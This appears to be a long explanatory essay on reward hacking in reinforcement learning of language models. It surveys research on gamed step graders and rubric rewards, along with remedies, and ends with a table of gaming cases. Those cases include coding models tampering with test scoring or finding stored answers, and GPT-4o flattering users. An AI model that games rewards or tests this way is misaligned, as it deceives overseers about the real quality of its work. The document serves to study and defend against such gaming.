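Choosing among finished answers puts much less optimization pressure on a grader than training against it. Picking the highest-scoring of 1,860 answers can make any kind of answer at most 1,860 times as common. If one answer in a million gets a wrongly high score, the chosen answer will be one of these less than 0.2 percent of the time. Training has no such limit, because it can reinforce these answers every time they appear, until the model writes little else.

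*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its reasoning models, makes a similar distinction. DeepSeek found step graders good at ranking finished answers and helpful in guiding a search, but gave three reasons for not training on their scores:

- It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labeling doesn't scale.
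- A learned grader "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the process.

DeepSeek instead trained its R1-Zero model with fixed rules that rewarded correct answers and the required format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The run sampled about 5.3 million answers, so a way of fooling a grader that appears in one answer per million would have turned up about five times.

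The objection about gaming applies to learned graders in general. DeepSeek also avoided learned graders of final answers for reasoning tasks, and its report has no experiment comparing them with graders of single steps. DeepSeek did use learned graders for general requests, where no rule could check the answer. It limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 training steps in the final stage because longer training on them could lead to gaming.

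### Training on step scores alone

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested training with a step grader as the only source of reward. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on problems from the 2024 AIME. In one run, a Skywork grader estimated after each step how likely the solution was to succeed, and the reward was its estimate after the last step. Another run used a Qwen grader that looks for the first error, and the reward was the lowest step score.

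With the Skywork grader, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy stayed near zero, peaking at 3 to 4 percent. The model had learned to write elaborate but flawed solutions. To see how much of the reward came from style, the researchers reworded solutions to 2025 AIME problems, which the model had not trained on, and kept the mathematics the same.

| Solutions to the 2025 problems | Average reward |
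|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training had raised the reward by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of this gain, or 43 percent. Rewording usually has a smaller effect. On ordinary solutions, it changed a larger Skywork grader's scores by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. The grader may also have overrated wrong mathematical content, so the remaining 57 percent of the gain doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning. Accuracy on the training problems was near zero, which makes such overrating more likely.

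With the Qwen grader, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write a single sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no error, so a grader that checks only for errors gives it full reward.

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that these graders detect fluency more than correct reasoning. They also support this by searching for strings of tokens that inflate the scores of flawed solutions. But the trained model was small and the problems were hard, so it produced few correct solutions for the graders to reward. The experiment also had no outcome reward, either alone or combined with step scores, so it can't show whether step scores are easier to game than an outcome reward. However, a reward for correct answers would have given the empty sentence nothing.

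A model rewarded only for the quality of its reasoning may lose its existing ability to solve problems. *PAPO* (2026) trained a model this way, using a grader's ratings as the only reward. Accuracy rose to 44.0 percent over the first 300 steps. Responses then grew much longer because wordier answers scored higher, while accuracy stopped improving. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6 to 2.4 percent within 100 steps as the reward reached its maximum of 1.0.

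### Why adding up step scores rewards padding

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on math problems, using an outcome reward plus rewards from learned graders. A correct answer received a reward of 5, and the step grader gave each reasoning step up to 1.

The model learned to write many short steps that contributed nothing to the reasoning, some only one word or an emoji. In one response, the opening steps scored above 0.9, while the steps "ready" and "nothing" scored 0.12 and 0.13. The reward added up the step scores, so even these low scores increased it. The response earned 146, of which a correct answer could account for at most 5.

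| Reward | Accuracy on MATH test problems (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9 |
| Outcome reward only | 30.6 |
| Outcome reward plus a learned grader of the finished solution | 30.6 |
| Outcome reward plus summed step scores | 11.2 |
| Outcome reward plus step scores with a bounded total | 31.4 |

The 11.2 percent is from the first of five passes through the training data, and accuracy got worse after that. Both learned graders started from the same base model, so comparing them is a fairly direct test of what step-by-step scoring adds, although they were trained on different labels. The grader of finished solutions gave one score per solution, however long it was, and did no harm. The step grader let the model get more reward just by writing more steps.

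### The sum and the minimum

One way to prevent padding is to reward the lowest step score. Suppose a solution has five steps that score 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9. They sum to 3.8. Ten filler steps at 0.9 would raise the sum to 12.8 but leave the minimum at 0.3.

| Response | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps, one of them weak | 3.8 | 0.76 | 0.3 |
| The same solution with ten filler steps | 12.8 | 0.85 | 0.3 |
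| Five sound steps at 0.9 each | 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| One empty opening sentence at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The padded solution earns the most under the sum, even though it contains a serious weakness. Padding gains nothing under the minimum, but the empty sentence scores higher than the sound solution. Each added step can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, so the safest response is a short one that makes no claims.

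In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) took correct solutions to grade-school math problems and searched for edits that made the answer wrong but raised the grader's overall score. They found 44 such edits when the overall score was the average of the step scores, but only one when it was the lowest step score. The largest gain among the 44 was 0.294, and adding confident "verification" steps often worked. On a second grader, the largest gain was only 0.005.

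*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compares the sum and the minimum during training. They trained Qwen models on about 8,000 math problems, using a grader trained on PRM800K. Their reward approximates the minimum with a weighted average that gives low scores much more weight. In the five-step example, this reward is 0.31 before padding and 0.32 after.

With the sum, training collapsed at step 25. The grader scored general thoughts about a problem higher than attempts to solve it, so the model learned to think aloud without attempting a solution, instead of adding filler after one as before. Adding an outcome reward on a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse.

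When the reward was the minimum of the step scores, training remained stable for more than 200 training steps. The best saved version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 49.3 percent on five math tests, compared with 48.3 percent for a model trained only on whether its answers were right. On one of the tests, it needed about 30 percent as many training steps to reach the same accuracy. But at step 270, the model began to game this reward too. It answered with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all, and the grader gave these replies high scores. Every run that used only the minimum eventually had this problem. The 49.3 percent doesn't reflect this late failure because it comes from the best saved version.

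Tiwari and colleagues' empty sentence is the same kind of failure with a different grader. Cheng and colleagues trace this kind of failure to their grader scoring each step from the text so far, so the score can't reflect whether anything useful will follow "Thank you." *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* also reports that one grader led to empty or nonsensical replies, and another led the model to write a single step and stop.

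With the minimum, but not with the sum, an outcome reward on a tenth of the problems was enough to keep training stable. It also raised the average score on the five tests to 53.3 percent. Stability still depended on the balance between the two rewards. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the step rewards for another model, training collapsed at step 365, within five updates after the answer-checker first accepted long, repetitive responses as correct.

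### Limiting the total without using the minimum

Gao and colleagues tried two other ways to stop padding from raising the reward. One of them, *Clip*, gives each step its score minus a threshold, capped at zero. With a threshold of 0.7, the five steps in the example receive 0, 0, 0, −0.4 and 0. A filler step that scores 0.9 adds nothing, and one that scores 0.12 lowers the total by 0.58. An empty reply also receives zero, so *Clip* still needs an outcome reward to encourage the model to solve the problem.

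In *Delta*, each step earns its own score minus the next step's score, except that the next-to-last step earns its full score and the last earns nothing. The five steps earn 0.1, −0.1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, which add up to 0.9, the score of the first step. The scores of the second, third and fourth steps cancel, as in potential-based shaping, so adding filler after the first step doesn't change the total. The model can still gain by raising the first score.

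Using Clip and Delta together prevented the gaming and the large loss it caused, but the resulting 31.4 percent in the table was less than a point above the result with the outcome reward alone.

### Graders that write out their reasoning

Cheng and colleagues suggested that graders might recognize empty replies if they reasoned in words before judging. *ScalePRM* (2025) trained such graders and found a different loophole. After attempting the real problem, the model appended another problem that was already solved. The grader read the whole response and gave it full marks.

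In this test, each grader gave a single verdict on the finished response. With two graders trained to check reasoning steps, the reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps. With a grader trained to judge only the outcome, training went smoothly until about training step 400 and then collapsed. Checking the reasoning steps therefore didn't make the verdict harder to game.

The researchers then required exactly one final answer with nothing after it. With this rule, one method that also used the grader's step judgments did better on every benchmark than training on known correct answers. This is good evidence that step graders can help in training, despite DeepSeek's experience. But how the step judgments entered the reward still mattered. When the average step score made up 40 percent of the reward and the verdict the other 60 percent, the reward and the number of steps rose together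 throughout training.

### Paying for steps only when the answer is right

A more direct remedy is to give no step reward unless the final answer is correct. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends this after a run in which a model earned separate rewards for good reasoning behavior and for correct answers. At training step 1,302, the total reward was still rising while accuracy fell. The book argues that reweighting the rewards only moves the problem, because the model can still earn the behavior rewards without being right.

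*H²R* (2026), which trains models on mathematical reasoning, also uses this rule. Without it, 34.2 percent of incorrect responses received high scores for their reasoning. A model could copy the conclusion it was supposed to prove and surround it with invalid steps.

*StructReward* (2026) gives an explicit formula:

$$R = 0.10\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.25\,R_{\text{right}} + 0.75\,R_{\text{right}}R_{\text{steps}}(1 + 0.15\,R_{\text{match}})$$

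$R_{\text{right}}$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{steps}}$ measures how well the steps agree with a reference solution, and $R_{\text{match}}$ checks that the last intermediate result agrees with the final answer. If each part ranges from 0 to 1, a wrong answer scores at most 0.10, even if every step matches the reference. A correct answer in the right format scores 0.35 with no matching steps and about 1.21 when every part is at its maximum. Good-looking reasoning therefore can't raise the score of a wrong answer above that of a right one.

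The reward in Clay and colleagues' AIME experiment lacked this protection. It gave 0.6 for one known near miss, answering 118 instead of 117. The model that never found the right answer raised its average reward to about 0.6, so it may have learned only to answer 118.

Gating step rewards in this way has two limits. It depends on the outcome check, so a program that replaces its own tests would receive the step rewards too. It also removes much of the reason for using step rewards, because they can no longer show which of several failed attempts came closest.

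Experiments support the protection more strongly than any gain in accuracy. In *PAPO*, multiplying the reasoning score by the outcome reward prevented the collapse to 2.4 percent, and accuracy peaked at 46.7 percent, but the combined reward performed much like the outcome reward alone. When all the answers in a group were correct, their reasoning scores were often too similar to provide much training signal.

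Designers who want step rewards to help with early failures can phase them out instead. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained an agent to edit video with both step and outcome rewards. When the step rewards had a fixed weight, they kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent kept gathering evidence with its tools but often stopped before committing to a final result. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 mitigated the problem. The phase-out has to end before gaming takes hold, and designers may not know in advance when that will be.

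### Updating the grader during training

A grader can also become less reliable as training changes the model it grades. The model starts to write responses unlike any the grader was trained on, and some of them receive undeserved high scores. Lightman and colleagues dealt with a milder version of this problem while collecting data, by repeatedly retraining their grader and sending human labelers the wrong solutions it had scored highest.

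A small change to the grader's instructions can sometimes block a known trick. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques and rewarded it for matching human ones. Late in training, the model repeated identical critiques, which raised its process reward while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then told the grader to check for repetition first. Clay and colleagues likewise told their grader to flag circular reasoning, and deducted 0.3 when it flagged an attempt that had the wrong answer.

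Shihab and Afrin retrained a grader on the misleading solutions they had found, then searched again from scratch. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 14.8 percent to between 3.7 and 7.4 percent. The largest undeserved increase in score fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212. This is a substantial improvement, but they tried a limited set of edits and didn't train a model against the retrained grader.

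They also show why fixing most known weaknesses may not be enough. In a simulation with 576 types of attack, patching 96 percent of them left one that was still 62 percent as severe as the worst original attack, and training against the grader could reinforce that attack.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tested how a model that had already learned to game its grader responded to changes in its reward. When the researchers blocked two of three known kinds of exploit, the model concentrated on the one that still earned reward. Training on the true reward for 80 steps reduced the measured rate of gaming to 3 percent. But when the researchers restored the original reward, gaming reached a sustained rate of 25 percent in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

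Correcting the grader after gaming begins may therefore suppress the gaming without removing what the model has learned about how to do it. Wang and colleagues add that a model and a grader that keep adapting to each other can settle into a form of gaming that is harder to detect. They cite evidence that a grader built only from a model's own judgments needs outside human preference data to stay reliable.

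## Experiments with rubrics of many criteria

Step graders suit problems that a model solves in stages. For open-ended requests, such as medical questions, developers more often use a rubric to divide the reward by quality. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

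Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader judges that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, and an answer earns the credit by avoiding it.

*Rubrics as Rewards* includes a rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because rapid correction is risky. The table applies the rubric to two invented answers. One states the right dose in a single sentence. The other works through the formula and mentions the risk, but recommends all 780 mEq.

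| Criterion | Weight | Short, correct answer | Long, dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the dose formula | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shows the calculation, then the adjusted dose | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Notes that the acidosis is severe and needs caution | 2 | 0 | 2 |
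| Gives the full dose without mentioning the risk | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | | 6/23 = 0.26 | 11/23 = 0.48 |

The dangerous answer earns almost twice as much as the correct one, although the grader has made no mistake.

### Credit that the grader gives by mistake

Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. Some runs used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and others a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded the answers, but its grades were not used in training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria. The strong grader agreed on 92 percent in both fields.

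Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit. They calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Field | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, about two-thirds of the newly credited criteria were undeserved by this measure. The true share may be higher, because one dissenting panel member was enough to exclude a criterion from the count. Training larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, did not help, as the rejected share again started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

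The damage also appeared on HealthBench, a separate test with physician-written rubrics. The model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong grader kept nearly all of its gain.

The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size:

- In 36.0 percent of cases, the criterion required several things and the grader accepted only some of them. With the bicarbonate rubric, for example, it might accept the patient's weight without his blood values.
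- In 34.6 percent, the grader filled in something the answer never stated. An answer that recommends 150 mEq might get credit for explaining why the dose is partial.
- In 29.4 percent, the grader matched too loosely. "Start with a cautious dose" might count as recommending about 150 mEq.

The strong grader made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions. That weakens one argument for having many criteria, which is that grading errors average out. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) notes that with $M$ equally weighted criteria, independent errors give the total only $1/M$ of the error variance of a single criterion, but systematic errors don't average out. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction by writing the grader's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise. Gaming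 occurs when training increases the bias term instead of quality. If a grader accepts vague statements on every criterion, adding criteria reduces the noise but leaves that bias for the model to exploit.

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested whether graders give credit to answers that lack the required content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and used another model to delete everything a criterion required, leaving general remarks in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0 percent of them, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8 percent. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent, and the criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines differ by region, but the grader gives it full credit.

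A model can also earn credit by asserting that its answer is correct. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes regrading answers after telling the grader to quote supporting text and give no credit for such assertions alone. The mean score fell from 0.83 to 0.42, although some of that drop may reflect stricter grading in general.

### What the rubric leaves out

A second problem remained even with a strong grader. Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of three judges compare the medical model trained with that grader against the untrained model. When the judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent. The table gives their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

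| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the criteria covered. Criteria that rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2 percent of the total weight. Those that rewarded the absence of something, such as a false statement, carried only 8.6 percent. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing every way an answer can mislead. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of absence criteria they met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

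These results broadly match what the multitask models of pay predict. Completeness earned reward while conciseness and relevance earned little, so the model learned to write longer answers that were less concise and relevant. Wang and Huang's distortion index is meant to detect this kind of imbalance before training. The safety result looks more like a show of safety than neglect of it, because the model met criteria for safety disclaimers far more often after training (60.4 percent, up from 25.6), yet its safety rating fell slightly.

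The fall in correctness is harder to interpret because the rating scale counted errors. One or two errors meant a 5, and three or four meant a 3, so a longer answer could get a lower rating even if the same share of its claims were false. Among answers to the same question, those that met more presence criteria contained more incorrect claims, but the share of claims that were incorrect did not rise.

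The study has other limits. All the judges were models, although they agreed with medical and science experts about as well as human graders agree with one another. When judging without the rubric, they had instructions to consider padding and pay special attention to false claims, which may have favored shorter answers. Each setting had only one training run, and the link between presence criteria and lower quality is a correlation.

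When the researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, instead of 1.02. They note that HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with 76.1 percent of the weight on presence. But the model never trained on those rubrics, so their balance can't explain why it wrote better answers there.

Most importantly, the study has no model trained on a single overall score for comparison. It shows that training on a long list of criteria can make a model's answers worse, but not that a single score would have done less harm.

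### Rubrics compared with a single overall score

*Rubrics as Rewards* compares several ways of grading medical answers, again with Qwen2.5-7B as the starting model. Every row of this table uses a single score from 1 to 10 as the reward, and only the information given to the grader changes.

| What the grader saw besides the question and answer | HealthBench score after training (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9 |
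| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9 |

The rubric clearly helped when one grader read all of it and gave a single score. Results were somewhat worse overall when the grader scored each criterion separately and a formula computed the weighted sum. The experiment therefore supports giving a grader detailed criteria more than it supports splitting the reward into separate scores.

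HealthBench also grades with rubrics, so a model could score higher on it for the same reasons that misled the rubric-based judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' study. GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, was a more independent test. The version in which the grader read a rubric and gave one score had a relative improvement in accuracy of up to 7 percent on it, compared with using a grader with no rubric.

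*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares a weighted checklist with an overall score from the same AI judge. The researchers sampled two answers to each request and used direct preference optimization to train the model to favor the higher-scoring one. The table gives results on two tests of following detailed instructions.

| Source of the preference | IFEval average | InFoBench overall |
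|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| AI judge, one overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| AI judge, average of four fixed qualities | 74.6 | 80.0 |
| Checklist written for each request | 78.6 | 84.1 |

Splitting the score into four fixed qualities did not reliably help, so the number of scores can't fully explain the checklist's advantage. The checklist's criteria were specific to each request, and small programs checked some of them exactly, which the overall judge couldn't do. The checklist also improved results on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where judges compare whole answers without a checklist.

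Before this success, the model gamed the reward in the first experiments by sometimes writing an overview of the answer instead of the answer. The researchers then added a criterion to every checklist, with the maximum weight, that required a direct, relevant answer in a suitable tone. The training method was probably also harder to game than GRPO, because the model learned from a fixed set of pairs and couldn't keep testing new answers on the grader.

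*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closest to testing splitting itself, because it keeps the wording of the criteria fixed and changes only how they become a reward. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, with three runs per method. They measured *coverage*, the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria, which resemble the training criteria. They also measured *appropriateness*, the score on physician-written criteria that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

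| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separately scored criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| The same sum, with answers 42 percent shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum over groups whose criteria must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score from a grader that reads every criterion | 36.7 | 34.9 |

The overall score did better than the sum on both measures and avoided nearly 40 percent of the loss in appropriateness. The model still ended 17 points below where it started, so splitting the reward explains only part of the loss. Length explains very little of it, since much shorter answers were no more appropriate. Length is therefore a less likely cause of the decline that Mahmoud and colleagues observed. The training questions didn't cause the loss either, since a model trained to imitate example answers from the same dataset reached 66.3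 for appropriateness.

The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases to look for the incentive behind the loss. Naming a concrete item without analyzing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A model could therefore increase its reward by dropping the key advice and adding a medical term.

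Grouping weakens this incentive because meeting a criterion earns nothing unless the model also meets the rest of the group. In a group of three equally weighted criteria, meeting one always earns a third of the group's weight under a simple sum. Under grouping, if the model independently meets each of the other two 20 percent of the time, meeting the first earns the group's full weight only 4 percent of the time. If it meets each of the others 90 percent of the time, meeting the first earns the full weight 81 percent of the time. Meeting a single easy criterion therefore earns little on average until the model is close to completing the group.

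With a simple sum of the criteria, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue. It rose by 16.0 in writing, and the researchers could not establish why. In science, combining the same criteria differently recovered at most 3.2 points. Most of the science criteria required real derivations, so a model couldn't meet them just by inserting a term.

### Dropping criteria at random

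Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe gaming as overfitting to a single brittle rubric. Varying the rubric during training might therefore reduce it. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, removed a random share of the criteria at each training step. They scored all attempts at the same question on the same remaining criteria, so the rewards stayed comparable. The table gives a stronger judge's scores for an 8-billion-parameter model on questions outside the training data.

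| Field and reward | Best score during training | Average over steps 400 to 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, about half the criteria dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, about half the criteria dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout barely changed the best score but slowed the later decline. Across three model sizes, the largest gains in the later average were 3.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. Dropping 30 to 50 percent of the criteria worked best. Dropping 60 percent was slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of quality. Giving more weight to the criteria on which attempts differed most lowered the later medical average to 27.0, below the result with no intervention.

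Randomly dropping criteria resembles the coin toss in contracts with hidden weights, but a model that maximizes expected reward is not averse to risk. *Rubric Dropout* shows that, before GRPO rescales the rewards, dropping criteria shrinks every answer's average lead over its group by the same proportion. Any benefit must therefore come from noise. Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, while another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has an even chance of being dropped, both leads average 2 points, but the first has a standard deviation of 2 and the second only 1. Training then gets a less reliable signal from tricks that satisfy one criterion than from broad improvements. This makes gaming harder to learn but does not reduce the room for it, because the full reward still favors the same answers.

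Near-duplicate criteria can undermine dropout. If three criteria measure the same thing and each has an independent 50 percent chance of being dropped, the chance that all three are dropped is only 12.5 percent. Dropping similar criteria together raises that chance to 50 percent, and doing so further improved the results in both fields.

Stopping training early might work even better than dropout. With the full rubric, the science model's score peaked at 67.5, well above the dropout run's later average of 57.4. The training reward keeps rising, so it can't be used to decide when to stop. Scores from a stronger judge can, although the judge used here cost 20 times as much per token as the training grader.

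Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less likely those answers become when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks as the model learns to write such answers without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score.

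### Repairing and revising the rubric

Designers can also look for weaknesses before training begins. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. If a second model confirms that the answer has a serious defect, a third revises the rubric to catch it, and the cycle repeats. In one example, a rubric checked only that an answer named Paris as the capital of France. An answer that placed Paris in Asia earned full reward until the repair added a criterion about the city's location.

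The researchers tested the repaired rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. The rubrics favored the better answer 77.09 percent of the time, compared with 73.97 percent for the best competing method and 70.11 percent for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question. Accuracy was only 71.69 percent when the attacking model described possible defects instead of writing out a complete bad answer.

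They then used GRPO to train three models on the rubrics. The repaired rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure, including every one that corrected for length or style, which is indirect evidence of less gaming. The repairs raised the average number of criteria on one benchmark only from 4.36 to 4.66, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them. The method still depends on models to recognize defects, and a mistaken judgment can introduce a bad criterion.

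An attack before training can't reveal everything a model will learn to do. MetaRubric therefore revises the rubric between stages of training, using the model's latest answers. It can replace a loose criterion such as "considers the patient's location" with "asks for the patient's location". It accepts a revision only if the original requirement stays the same and grades under the new wording agree better with reference judgments on separate cases. It also shifts weight toward criteria the model often fails, without letting minor criteria outweigh essential ones.

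To prevent credit for missing content, the grader gives each criterion three scores and counts only the lowest: whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether the required content is present and whether evidence supports it. Compared with ordinary GRPO and a fixed grader, the full method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions, by 6.0 to 20.4 points. It raised scores on the harder part of HealthBench by 2.5 to 3.2 points. MetaRubric also added rewards for specific facts and new versions of the training questions, so these figures don't show how much the rubric revisions contributed. Shan and Shao warn that revising a rubric alongside the model it trains can create feedback loops and let the criteria drift.

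### Penalizing what an answer should avoid

If rubrics mostly reward the presence of content, adding negative criteria is an obvious remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, the HealthBench score was 37.2 percent with or without negative criteria. The researchers suggest that the language model that wrote the criteria was bad at predicting which mistakes would matter.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports better results with *failure clauses*, which cancel all the credit for a group of criteria. For example, a group might earn no credit if the answer delays urgent care. When the researchers added an unnecessary high-risk test to an answer, the ordinary summed reward rose by only 0.3 points, while the reward with rewritten groups and failure clauses fell by 5.8. In training, removing the failure clauses lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5, a modest difference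 given the variation between runs.

A model can make up for a deduction of a few points by adding other rewarded material, but a failure clause prevents this within the failed group. The total still adds up the groups, however, so a model can compensate for failing one group by completing another. The answers also remained long, at about 9,800 characters compared with 3,000 before training.

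## Recorded cases of gaming under each kind of reward

Researchers found many well-known cases of gaming by accident while working on something else. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behavior by AI systems, 16 of them new firsthand accounts from the scientists involved. Some are successes, such as AlphaGo's famous move, but many are cases of gaming. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) adds cases from METR, an organization that tests how well AI models handle long tasks on their own. The table sorts a selection of cases by the reward or score the system was raising.

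| Kind of reward | System | What earned reward | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Simulated bicycle | Moving toward a goal | Rode in circles |
| Local | Boat in the game CoastRunners | Each target hit | Circled three targets that kept reappearing |
| Local | Army in the game StarCraft II | Damage to enemy units | Let enemy shields recover, then attacked again |
| Local | Players of the game NetHack | Kills, gold and depth reached | Stayed near the start and killed monsters |
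| Local | Brick-stacking robot | Height of a brick's underside | Flipped the brick over |
| Outcome | Robotic claw | Appearing to a human judge to hold an object | Moved between the camera and the object |
| Outcome | OpenAI's o3 and other coding models | Passing tests or scoring well on them | Interfered with the scoring or found the stored answer |
| Added signal | OpenAI's GPT-4o | Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside other rewards | Flattered users |
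| Added signal | Several OpenAI models | A playful, "nerdy" style | Mentioned goblins |

### Collecting the same reward again

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated cyclist to balance and ride to a goal. They rewarded it for moving toward the goal but didn't penalize it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. The robot in the corridor example gained reward in a similar way, by pacing.

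In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, the boat gamed a reward made up of local signals, although the case can look at first like a failure of an outcome reward. People who play the game try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the researchers used the game's score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect success in the race. The boat found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored about 20 percent more than human players on average.

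The researchers treated the score as an outcome, but it was the sum of local rewards for hitting targets. A single reward for winning the race would not have rewarded circling in the lagoon. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy.

Whether rewarding each target leads to gaming can also depend on the layout of the course. Dharna and colleagues think the boat probably wouldn't have learned to circle if the targets had stood elsewhere or the course had no lagoon. If the targets had never reappeared, the boat could have collected each one only once and would have had to travel along the course to find more.

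In StarCraft II, a strategy game, researchers trained a team of agents to fight small battles and rewarded them for damaging enemy units. Some of these units have shields that recover over time. Dharna and colleagues report that the agents passed up chances to destroy such units, waited for their shields to recover and then damaged the units again.

Potential-based shaping would have removed this loop by deducting reward each time the shields recovered. It wouldn't have stopped the agents from breaking the simulator itself, which they learned to do after a patch closed the shield loophole.

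NetHack shows why designers accept these risks. In this dungeon game, a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and returning to the surface. A reward for winning alone would leave less room for gaming, but trained agents win so rarely that they would learn nothing from it. Researchers therefore usually train them on the game's score, which also rewards killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly.

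### Producing a result that only looks right

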